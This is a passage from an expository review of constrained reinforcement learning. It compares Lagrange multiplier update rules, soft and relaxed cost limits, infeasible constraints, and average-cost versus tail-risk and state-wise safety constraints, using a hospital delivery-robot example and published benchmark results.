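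In Goal at a limit of 10, the lower return of the compliant policies looks more like a real effect of keeping within the limit. The fixed weight and gradient ascent both complied and earned similar returns of 5.8 and 6.6, far below those of the violating PID policies. This similarity makes a failed run a less likely explanation, but both methods used PPO and could share its weaknesses.

The measured loss in return from meeting the constraint can depend on the learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues ran a small test on Circle with SAC, an algorithm that also learns from stored experience, using 15 fixed weights and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's and a less favourable trade-off between return and cost.

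### ADRC reduces violations during training

Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC, the rule that estimates disturbances and gradually tightens its target, on three simulated robots: Car, Racecar and Ant. Each robot attempted four tasks with a cost limit of 25. They combined ADRC, PID and gradient ascent with PPO, TRPO and two algorithms that reuse stored experience, DDPG and TD3, and ran each combination with five seeds.

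Most of the results describe behaviour during training. The table gives the percentage of PPO training episodes that exceeded the limit in four of the 12 robot–task pairs.

| Robot and task | Gradient ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| Car, Circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| Racecar, Goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| Racecar, Push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

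ADRC had the fewest violations in all four pairs, while PID beat gradient ascent in only two. Even with ADRC, the average cost over training was above 25 in every pair except Car Circle.

The advantage was less consistent with the other algorithms. In Car Button with DDPG, about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit under all three rules. In Racecar Button, gradient ascent had fewer violations than ADRC with both DDPG (76% against 85%) and TD3 (72% against 84%).

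The published tables also appear to contain a labelling error. The DDPG, TD3 and TRPO results for Car Push in one table reappear under Car Goal in another, with the gradient ascent and PID results swapped for DDPG and TD3. ADRC has the fewest violations in both versions, but readers can't tell from these numbers whether gradient ascent or PID did better.

Part of ADRC's benefit comes from its moving target. In Racecar Goal with PPO, ordinary PID exceeded the limit in 79% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of ADRC that used the same gains as PID but had the moving target, and it exceeded the limit in 54%. Letting the observer gain adapt as well reduced this to 33%. A designer could therefore get much of the improvement by adding a moving target to an existing PID rule.

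### Fewer training violations don't guarantee a better policy

Violations during training matter if the delivery robot learns in the corridor, where each one can be a real collision. In a simulator, a collision damages nothing, so the hospital mainly cares about the final policy. All the results here come from simulators, and Zhang and colleagues name real robots as future work.

In a separate test on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues compared seven methods with three seeds each. PDO, an older Lagrangian method, exceeded the limit in 32% of training episodes, more than any other method. Yet its final policies had the highest return, 2,469, and the lowest cost, 5.8.

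The same test included the method of Tessler and colleagues, with and without ADRC. Without ADRC, 18% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25, and the final policies had a return of 2,297 and a cost of 15.0. With ADRC, there were no training violations, but the final return was 1,642 and the cost 10.2. Both versions produced policies that met the limit on average, so meeting it did not require the drop of more than a quarter in return that came with ADRC.

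ADRC helped much more on Hopper. The method of Tessler and colleagues ended at a return of 1,555 and a cost of 37.5 without ADRC, and at 1,249 and 9.3 with it. TRPO with ADRC reached 1,471 at a cost of 10.7. If a fixed number of points is subtracted from the return for each unit of cost, the violating policy outscores Tessler and colleagues' method with ADRC when that penalty is below about 10.8 points, but outscores TRPO with ADRC only when it is below about 3.1. As in Ant, compliance appears to sacrifice much less return when the compliant policy is better trained.

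ADRC can also improve both return and cost. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the final TRPO policies had a return of 36.3 and an average cost of 19.0 with ADRC, compared with 28.7 and 21.3 with PID.

### Structural Dual Adaptation on camera and speed tasks

Yu and colleagues tested Structural Dual Adaptation, which computes λ directly from each batch, on the HASARD benchmark. Its agents act on first-person colour images in six scenarios, each at three difficulty levels. The cost limit is 5 in three scenarios and 50 in the other three.

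The new rule combined with PPO was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. In six settings, it had a higher return than human players, whose results were averaged over ten episodes.

PID's average cost met the limit in nine settings and exceeded it by at most 5% in the other nine. The difference in return between methods was sometimes much larger. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, Structural Dual Adaptation earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8.

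A better choice of λ may not explain that gap. Ordinary PPO, with no cost penalty, earned only 9.7 in the same setting. Since a limit can't raise the best possible return, the ordinary PPO runs must have been far from optimal. Yu and colleagues compared five new runs of their own with archived results for the older methods, mostly three runs per setting. The penalty may have helped the agent learn, or the new runs may have differed from the archived ones in other ways.

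They also tested five speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. These tests included gradient ascent but not PID.

| Task | Gradient ascent: return | Cost | Structural Dual Adaptation: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 | 22.5 | 3,200 | 19.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 18.7 | 3,027 | 19.8 |
| Hopper | 962 | 14.0 | 1,682 | 14.7 |
| Swimmer | 65 | 28.0 | 116 | 20.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,982 | 13.5 | 3,147 | 14.2 |

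Gradient ascent and the new rule produced similar returns on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but training violations differed more. On Ant, the cost was above the limit in 38.7% of logged updates with gradient ascent and in 6.7% with the new rule. On Walker2d, the figures were 41.7% and 13.0%.

Penalising cost early explains only part of this. Structural Dual Adaptation can start penalising cost at half the limit, so Yu and colleagues built a simpler rule that starts at the same point but doesn't adjust to the current average cost. On Ant, the simpler rule exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, and its final return was nearly the same. Gradient ascent with a stricter target might also reduce violations, so it would be a useful further comparison.

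### Did the older rules get a fair test?

Neither group of inventors tuned the older update rules as thoroughly as its own. Zhang and colleagues used a single setting for gradient ascent and another for PID on every task. For ADRC, they also tried five speeds for tightening the target and three values for each of its two main gains.

In those trials, reducing one ADRC gain from 1 to 0.1 cut the share of violating episodes in Car Push with PPO from 86% to 16%. Gradient ascent had 46% and PID 67% in the same comparison, so ADRC would have ranked last with a gain of 1. A similar search over PID's settings might have improved its result too.

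Chance may also account for some of the differences. As Zhang and colleagues increased the speed at which the target tightened, the share of violating episodes in Car Push went from 45% to 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. Such irregular changes suggest that results varied a lot between runs. In Racecar Goal with TRPO and gradient ascent, 64% of episodes violated the limit in the main results and 87% in the tuning results.

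Yu and colleagues tried six values of β and three values of τ for Structural Dual Adaptation on Ant. The default value of each gave the highest return. They reported no similar search for gradient ascent.

The Hopper results suggest that gradient ascent, the older rule, could have done much better. Yu and colleagues found an average return of 962 with gradient ascent, with a standard deviation of 753, and 1,682 with their own rule, Structural Dual Adaptation. Spoor and colleagues also used gradient ascent with PPO on Hopper, at a cost limit of 25, and averaged 1,683 with a standard deviation of 38. Their average cost was 24.5, higher than the 14.7 of Structural Dual Adaptation but still within the limit. They used gradient rescaling and trained for 35 million steps, whereas the Ant runs of Yu and colleagues lasted 10 million. Differences in training may explain the new rule's whole advantage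 in return on Hopper.

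## What if the limit is soft or cannot be met?

Suppose the hospital tightens its limit from two collisions per shift to 0.2. Even Creeper can't meet it, because people and trolleys in the crowded corridor still bump into the robot 0.5 times per shift. With a step size of 0.5, gradient ascent raises λ by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 after every batch. No policy can meet the limit, so λ keeps rising, reaching 150 after 1,000 updates and 1,500 after 10,000.

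At first this does no harm, because the robot keeps driving as Creeper. But suppose a sixth policy, Hider, stays at its charging station for the whole shift. It delivers nothing, and passers-by still bump into it 0.49 times per shift on average. Creeper earns 40 points more but has 0.01 more collisions per shift, so the two score equally when λ is 4,000. λ passes that value after about 27,000 updates. Hider then scores higher, and the hospital loses all its deliveries in return for one fewer collision every 100 shifts.

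With neural networks, training may break down before that. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), an agent was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. Its multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that describes the same kind of experiment, attributes the collapse to increasingly large policy changes.

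Roy and colleagues keep these changes small by making the multipliers and the weight on return sum to 1, which has much the same effect as dividing the objective by 1 + λ. This stabilises training, but the weight on return still keeps shrinking for as long as the violation lasts.

### Impossible, undiscovered and expensive limits

The growth of λ gives some information about the violation. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), so over K updates the average cost exceeds the limit by at most

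(λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this bound for its own algorithm. If λ grows more slowly than in proportion to K, the bound shrinks to zero and the long-run average cost meets the limit. Linear growth, as in the crowded corridor, suggests that the violation persists.

It doesn't prove that the limit is impossible, though. The same paper constructs a one-step problem in which λ grows forever because the learned cost estimate doesn't reflect the danger of an unsafe action, so the policy has no direction in which to reduce the cost. A compliant policy may also exist but be hard to reach. The thesis describes agents that settled on trivial behaviour that met the constraints, and they could hardly change it without breaking them. Adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes pushed them through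 non-compliant policies to better compliant ones. That remedy can't help the hospital, where no compliant policy exists.

A low return also doesn't prove that a limit cannot be met. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to every Safety-Gymnasium task it used. On Push and Button, returns fell close to zero for all four methods. But PPO with a Lagrange multiplier averaged a cost of 19.8 on Push and 18.5 on Button, so the limit could be met on both tasks, although doing so greatly reduced the return.

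### The case for accepting some violation

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) argue for soft limits in reinforcement learning in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. They say designers often set limits wrongly because the system is complex or there is no simulator in which to check the limit beforehand. For example, a product manager may want to improve one measure without letting another drop by more than "approximately X%", where X is often a guess and may be unachievable.

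They also note that many violations are undesirable but not catastrophic. A controller that exceeds its energy budget wastes energy but can still complete its task, and some extra energy may make its movement smoother or faster. In such cases they want an algorithm that meets the limit if it can and otherwise finds a good compromise between return and the size of the violation.

They start from D4PG, an actor–critic algorithm for continuous control that learns from stored experience, and add the multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues. The result, RC-D4PG (for "reward constrained"), updates λ by gradient ascent, starting from zero, so it cannot stop λ from growing when the limit is out of reach. Their new algorithm, *MetaL*, is the same except that it also learns the step size for λ.

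### How MetaL adjusts the step size

MetaL writes the step size as η₀e^a, where η₀ is fixed and a is adjustable. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the recorded cost of a past episode and compute λ′ = max(0, λ + η₀e^a(J_C − d)).
2. Draw a batch of stored experience and split it into a training part and a validation part.
3. On the training part, update the critic to predict future reward minus λ′ times future cost. Update the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
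4. On the validation part, measure the updated critic's squared prediction error, still using λ′. Change a slightly in the direction that reduces this error.

The first three steps are the inner update, which is ordinary constrained training. The fourth is the outer update. It needs a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of a loss with respect to a setting of the learning procedure. The step size affects λ′, λ′ affects what the critic learns, and both affect the critic's error, so the chain rule gives the derivative:

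a ← a + 2η_a · δ · c · η₀e^a · (J_C − d) · (1 − 2η_c g)

Here η_a and η_c are the step sizes for a and the critic, c is the cost at the sampled time step, and g measures how much the critic's update changes its prediction. The error δ is positive if the outcome was better than the critic predicted and negative if it was worse. So when the last bracket is positive and the policy is over its limit, costly steps that turn out worse than predicted reduce the step size.

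Calian and colleagues examined this behaviour on cartpole, in which a moving cart must swing a pole upright. When the limit was achievable, the step size grew while the violation was large and shrank once the cost reached the limit. When they considered the limit unsolvable, the violation remained and a fell, so e^a reduced the step size towards zero. λ then settled, and the policy could learn to maximise reward at a nearly constant penalty.

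The updates of λ and a both contain the factor e^a, so they slow down together. If the other factors stayed constant, the step size after t updates would fall in proportion to 1/t, and λ would grow only logarithmically. It would rise about as much between 1,000 and 10,000 updates as between 10,000 and 100,000, whereas gradient ascent would raise it ten times as much in the second period.

The value at which λ settles depends on the critic's errors, the step sizes and the history of the run, so nobody chooses it directly. None of these factors measures how bad a violation is. A smaller λ also makes the penalties smaller, which may reduce the critic's error even when violations are serious. Calian and colleagues justify using the critic's error as a target by arguing that the policy relies on an accurate critic. This target also worked best in their tests, and the policy's own loss worked worst.

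### Results on four control tasks

The experiments used cartpole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Each constraint limited the angles or speeds of the pole or the robot's joints. Calian and colleagues tested each task with three cost limits and four values of a "safety coefficient", where lower values produce more violations. This gave 48 settings, and they averaged their results over eight seeds. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the maximum return per episode was 1,000.

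They ranked the agents by *penalised return*:

penalised return = return − 1,000 × overshoot

The reported costs are consistent with being the share of time steps on which the agent breaks the constraint. If so, an overshoot of 0.1 means that this share is 10 percentage points above the limit, and the agent loses 100 points.

| Agent | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
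| RC-D4PG | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

MetaL's overshoot is half the unconstrained agent's, and its return is less than 1% lower. Every agent has a positive average overshoot because Calian and colleagues deliberately included tasks that they considered unsolvable within the limit. The agents with the two largest fixed weights score below the agent with no constraint. On the humanoid, a weight of 100 stopped the robot from walking and reduced the return from 870 to 1.3, but the overshoot was 0.62, the same as without a constraint.

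The units help explain why these weights did so badly. A fixed weight of 1 deducts one point for every step that breaks the constraint, up to 1,000 points per episode. The penalised return uses the same rate, so weights of 10 and 100 train the agent with penalties 10 and 100 times as high as those in the final score.

### How much depends on the 1,000?

Calian and colleagues chose 1,000 so that a high return and a satisfied constraint would count equally. A different number can change the order. The break-even weights follow from the overshoots implied by the penalised returns, which are more precise than the rounded column. The unconstrained agent beats RC-D4PG if a unit of overshoot costs less than about 860 points. RC-D4PG beats MetaL if it costs more than about 3,700. (The rounded column gives about 870 and 3,900.)

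MetaL's first place is fairly robust, however. It has the highest score of all seven agents at any violation penalty between about 26 and 3,350 points. Above that range, the agent with a fixed weight of 1 scores highest, until RC-D4PG passes it at about 12,900. A designer with a hard limit would not need any of these penalties.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | RC-D4PG: return | Overshoot | MetaL: return | Overshoot | Break-even weight |
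|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 583 | 0.08 | 853 | 0.20 | 2,290 |
| Humanoid | 295 | 0.47 | 857 | 0.47 | 65,700 |
| Quadruped | 906 | 0.13 | 999 | 0.17 | 2,430 |
| Walker | 810 | 0.00 | 976 | 0.13 | 1,280 |

On the humanoid, RC-D4PG lost almost two thirds of the return and reduced the overshoot by less than 0.01. Such a small reduction could be noise, so the exact break-even figure means little, but unreachable limits are so damaging because they can cause this kind of collapse in return. On the walker, by contrast, RC-D4PG almost met the limit and kept 83% of MetaL's return, so a hospital that values compliance might well prefer it.

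Calian and colleagues call a task unsolvable when the agent can't perform it well while meeting the constraint, whereas a CMDP is infeasible only if no policy meets the constraint at all. On cartpole, fixed weights of 1, 10 and 100 produced no overshoot at any of the limits or safety coefficients tested, and on the walker the same was true of 10 and 100. Compliant policies therefore existed in every setting of these two tasks. The compliant cartpole agents earned only about 162 points, which suggests that they rarely balanced the pole. Calian and colleagues criticise RC-D4PG for "overfitting" to the constraint on such tasks, but accepting a low return is correct if the limit is hard.

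MetaL's advantage over a fixed weight is smaller than in the overall table if the designer uses the best of the four weights for each task. The average penalised return would then be 649, compared with MetaL's 678, and the whole difference comes from the humanoid. On the quadruped and the walker, a weight of 1 did slightly better than MetaL. But the designer would have to find those weights by trial, which MetaL avoids. MetaL is sensitive to its initial step size, but it beat RC-D4PG at every value tested.

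### Relaxing a limit at a stated price

A cap on λ is a simpler way to stop it from growing. In the Lagrangian game, the opponent responds to any violation with the highest λ allowed, so with a cap of γ the robot maximises

J_R − γ × overshoot

The cap is therefore the penalty for a violation. With γ = 10 and the hospital's unreachable limit of 0.2, Creeper scores 37, Steady 52 and Brisk 37, so the robot drives as Steady. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding equivalence for supervised learning, where each data point has its own limit and multiplier. MetaL's experiments did not include a comparison with a multiplier capped at one point per violating step, which would have optimised the penalised return directly.

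Some designers limit how much reward a violation can cancel, though they don't describe it that way. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022), the multipliers and the weight on reward sum to 1, and the multipliers together may not exceed 1/2. One unit of cost can therefore cancel at most one unit of reward. The multipliers also stay fixed until the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes.

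Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the price explicit and let it rise with the size of the relaxation. Their algorithm chooses the policy and an amount u by which to relax the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

The designer supplies h, the penalty for relaxing the limit by u. At the solution, the added penalty for relaxing the limit slightly more equals λ, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a shadow price. The algorithm stops relaxing the limit when the added penalty would equal the reward gained.

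Suppose the hospital keeps its limit of 0.2 and uses h(u) = αu², so the marginal penalty for slack is 2αu. If the robot can randomise between policies, the results for three values of α are as follows.

| α | Relaxed limit | Return | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 54 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 70 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.5 | 5 |

With α = 10, the marginal penalty for slack is 20 points per collision at u = 1. This equals the slope of the frontier between Creeper and Steady, so the robot mixes those two policies. With α = 2, the marginal penalty at two collisions is 7.2 points per collision. That is less than the slope between Creeper and Steady but more than the slope on Steady's other side, so the robot uses Steady alone.

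During training, the slack u rises while λ is above the marginal penalty for more slack, and λ rises while the cost is above the relaxed limit. The violation can fall to zero because training adjusts the limit as well as the policy. Ding and colleagues prove convergence without assuming that the original limit can be met. One of their two algorithms converges only on average over training, while the other uses optimistic updates and its latest policy converges.

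One of their tests uses a larger version of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' monitoring task, with the minimum times for the two regions set too high to meet both. Without relaxation, the robot ignored its main task, which was to monitor the third area. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three, and a higher penalty for relaxing the limits led to less relaxation. These were small simulated problems, and they leave extending the theory to function approximation, which would include neural networks, for future work.

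### Ranking limits instead of pricing them

When two limits conflict, the designer can state which one takes priority. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies a car that learns by copying an expert driver. One constraint caps the car's total acceleration, and the other requires it to brake hard enough to stop for a pedestrian. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that sees a pedestrian 8 metres ahead has to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared. If the cap is 4, the car can't satisfy both constraints.

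The method combines multipliers with squared penalties on the violations, and shrinks the penalty for acceleration relative to the penalty for unsafe braking. For convex problems in which the braking constraint can be met on its own, training provably meets that constraint first, then makes the acceleration violation as small as possible, and only then copies the expert as closely as it can.

| Driver | Collision rate |
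|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits, equal priority | 14% |
| Both limits, pedestrians first | 0% |

The car is a toy example, and its neural network falls outside the convex theory. Still, the results show that an algorithm can break both limits when they conflict and the designer gives them equal priority. In this case, it broke them less than the expert did.

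Ranking policies by overshoot first and return second avoids having to decide how much return would justify a given overshoot. This suits pedestrian safety but can be too strict elsewhere. Under this rule, the hospital's robot would choose Hider over Creeper and deliver nothing to avoid 0.01 collisions per shift.

### Should an optimiser move the limit?

A hospital that asks for a limit of 0.2 collisions and receives a robot that averages two may object that it never agreed to a looser limit. If the limit is unreachable, the people responsible for it could openly raise it, widen the corridor or decide not to use the robot. They lose the chance to make that choice if an algorithm relaxes the limit during training. This objection fits Ramirez and colleagues' view that non-negotiable requirements need explicit constraints.

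*SB-TRPO* (2025) goes further and objects to any positive cost limit when the agent must never enter an unsafe state. The amount of violation an algorithm needs to learn varies greatly between tasks, so a positive limit partly defines what is safe and partly serves as a setting that makes training work. This criticism applies more strongly to MetaL than to an ordinary CMDP, because MetaL's final overshoot depends on the critic's errors. However, setting the limit to zero doesn't make it achievable in a crowded corridor.

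Supporters of relaxation reply that designers may not know beforehand whether a limit can be met. Ding and colleagues give the example of dividing a budget among many users whose needs are unknown, and note that safety constraints in training can differ from those on a real robot. *Resilient Constrained Learning* adds that designers can often judge a requirement's effect on performance only by solving the learning problem. Even when a problem is clearly infeasible, designers rarely know in advance which limits to relax, according to *A Control Co-Design Framework to Achieve Solution Feasibility in Energy System Optimization* (2026). In that paper, every possible design broke at least one of two limits, and relaxing only the second still left no solution.

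This reply justifies relaxing a limit during training, but not deploying the result without asking the hospital. An explicit penalty for relaxing the limit makes it easier to ask, because the hospital can compare the relaxed limits of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.7 collisions with the returns they allow, then accept one or reject all three. MetaL produces a single compromise, and the hospital can't tell from λ's final value why the algorithm stopped there.

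## Is a policy safe if its average cost is within the limit?

Suppose the cost limit is an average of 25 per episode. One policy has zero cost in 90% of its episodes and a cost of 240 in the other 10%. Its average is 24, so it complies. Another policy has a cost of 26 in every episode, so it violates the limit, even though its worst episode has only about a ninth of the cost of the first policy's worst.

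Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ doesn't correct this, because gradient ascent updates λ using only the average cost. The update lowers λ for the first policy and raises it for the second.

A limit on the average cost restricts extreme costs to some extent. Costs such as collisions can't be negative, so a policy that averages 25 or less can reach 250 or more in at most 10% of its episodes. But a policy can comply with a limit of 25 and still exceed 25 in almost every episode. For example, a policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest averages 24.96.

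### Three stricter limits

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost may be too high:

Pr(C > d) ≤ δ

Here C is the cost of a single episode and δ is the largest acceptable share of episodes above the limit. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, use a version for unsafe states, which requires the system to stay safe at all N steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They say that a limit on the average leaves a roughly 50% chance of violation. That is plausible if costs vary evenly around the limit, but the compliant policies above exceed the limit in 10% and 96% of episodes.

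A *tail-cost constraint* limits the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du ≤ d, with u running from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With α = 0.1, the formula averages the costs of the worst 10% of episodes. A policy that meets this constraint also meets the limit on average and exceeds it in fewer than 10% of episodes.

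A *state-wise constraint* forbids even a single unsafe step:

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t

The function h measures danger in state s_t and is positive when the state is unsafe.

The table applies each limit to several policies, with δ = 5% and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. Any episode the table doesn't mention has a cost of 0.

| Episode costs | Average ≤ 25 | At most 5% above 25 | Worst tenth ≤ 25 | No unsafe step |
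|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in every episode | No (26) | No (100%) | No (26) | No |
| 26 in 96% | Yes (24.96) | No (96%) | No (26) | No |
| 240 in 10% | Yes (24) | No (10%) | No (240) | No |
| 600 in 4% | Yes (24) | Yes (4%) | No (240) | No |
| 240 in 1% | Yes (2.4) | Yes (1%) | Yes (24) | No |

The fourth policy passes the chance constraint because that constraint does not measure how severe a violation is. The last policy passes the tail test because the test averages cost over the worst tenth of episodes, so nine harmless episodes offset one with a very high cost.

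Peng, Duan and colleagues prefer chance constraints to worst-case guarantees, which they consider too conservative and usable only when random disturbances are bounded. For example, if a visitor could step in front of the delivery robot at any distance, a strict guarantee against collisions might require the robot to stay parked.

A high safety target can also make λ slower to recover. Suppose the target is 99.9% and the current policy is safe in 60% of attempts. One update adds 0.399 to the accumulated violation. A perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001 per update, so it would need 399 updates to reverse that increase, and the policy may be too cautious during that time. Peng, Duan and colleagues therefore pause or slow the accumulation while the violation is large, and rely on a proportional term instead.

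### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the tail costs of five algorithms that limit expected cost. They used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes and called it tail-safe if the average cost of its ten highest-cost episodes was 25 or less.

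Only one task, PointGoal1, included all five algorithms.

| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Return | Average cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The other two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, had two algorithms each, with tail costs between 246 and 455. None of the nine combinations of task and algorithm was tail-safe, and only CPO on PointGoal1 met the limit on average.

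A later comparison in the same study gives two clearer examples on PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 but a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study, had an average cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. Because OQ-SAC's tail cost was about ten times its average, the ten worst episodes in each set of 100 accounted for nearly all of its cost.

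Measuring tail cost instead of average cost can also change how a compliant policy compares with a violating one. When average cost is penalized, TRPO-Lagrangian outscores CPO on PointGoal1 only if the penalty weight is below about 0.8 (22.8/28). When tail cost is penalized, TRPO-Lagrangian outscores CPO at any weight.

### When training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 single-seed training runs:

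- One approach learned which states were safe enough for pursuing reward and tried to reduce danger elsewhere.
- Another added the remaining cost budget to the state and replaced the reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
- The third adjusted λ using an estimate of tail cost from the ten latest training episodes. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, which makes for a noisy signal.
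- The fourth predicted the distribution of future costs for each action and penalised its upper end.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through to do its task.

They had more success on four running tasks with a speed limit. OQ-SAC penalises the highest quarter of predicted future costs with a fixed weight, and tries actions that look promising under optimistic estimates while collecting data.

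| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three tasks and on four of five seeds in Walker2d. But on Ant, SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe and had a higher return than OQ-SAC, so limiting the average cost was enough there.

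Penalising the tail wasn't essential on Hopper either. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average predicted cost was also tail-safe on every seed, with a return of 1,246. In a single-seed test, PPO-Lagrangian trained with a limit of 5 instead of 25 returned 1,319 with a tail cost of zero. Lowering the limit didn't produce a tail-safe PPO policy on HalfCheetah.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail of the cost distribution was controllable when policies could reliably produce episodes with both low cost and high return. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all HalfCheetah test episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d test episodes, and the median return of those episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, the episodes within the limit had almost no return. On PointButton1, some episodes had both low cost and high return, but only 7% of test episodes were within the limit.

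A policy can stay within the limit in most episodes and still have a high tail cost. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the limit, but the tail cost was 116 and the return was slightly negative. With one hazard, the tail cost was 40.9 and the return was 27.9. These results come from a single seed. In the broader comparison, only running tasks had a controlled tail, so it can't separate the effect of safe, high-return episodes from other differences between running and navigation.

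### One multiplier per state

With a single λ, the delivery robot faces the same penalty rate in an empty corridor as at a blind corner. A state-wise method gives each state x its own multiplier λ(x), and maximises

J_R(π) − E[λ(x)F(x)]

where F(x) is the predicted future cost from state x, and the expectation is over starting states. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to estimate the multipliers.

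Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why using a network to set the multipliers makes the usual oscillations worse. Each multiplier still lags behind the policy, and an error in one also spreads to similar states. Raising the penalty at the blind corner may raise it in the safe corridor next to it. Once the robot avoids the corner, new training data rarely include it, so the network may lose the penalty there and the robot may return. An ordinary gradient step also changes the network's parameters rather than the multipliers directly, so the multipliers may not change by the intended amounts.

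Their remedy, ALaM, adds a squared penalty on violations, with strength ρ. This immediately raises the effective multiplier, much like the proportional term in a PID rule. ALaM then trains the network to output a specific target for each state:

target = max(0, λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − 0.1))

Suppose ρ is 5. If the corner has a multiplier of 2 and a predicted cost of 0.5, its target is 4. If the corridor has a multiplier of 0.5 and a predicted cost of zero, its target is 0.

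The 0.1 is a tolerance that Zhang, Yang and colleagues added in their experiments to avoid overly cautious policies. Without it, no target could be lower than the current multiplier, because predicted costs can't be negative. But the tolerance also means the constraint no longer forbids every violation. With their discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step certain to happen 230 steps later counts as slightly less than 0.1.

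On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods compared. It was also more stable than a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. The oscillations became stronger again when the network was trained by gradient ascent with the squared penalty kept, so the targets seem to matter too. The learned multipliers rose around obstacles as the robot's speed increased, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

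The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy. Neural-network policies generally don't satisfy these conditions.

### Limiting the worst step

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of an episode:

V(s₀) = max over t of h(s_t)

If V is zero or below, every step is safe. Because V is a maximum, safe steps can't offset an unsafe one as they can in an average. A robot too close to a door to brake in time may still be in a safe state, but its V is positive because it will soon hit the door.

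The algorithm learns to predict the lowest V achievable from each state. Where safety is still possible, it optimises for reward using only actions it predicts will preserve safety. Elsewhere, it favours actions that reduce the worst violation. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. The policy can therefore represent distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, without averaging them into a path through the middle.

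Li and colleagues compared it on Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks with two methods that limit average cost and two that have state-wise objectives. The average-cost methods used a limit of 25.

| Method | Type of limit | Swimmer: return | Cost | HalfCheetah: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | State-wise | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
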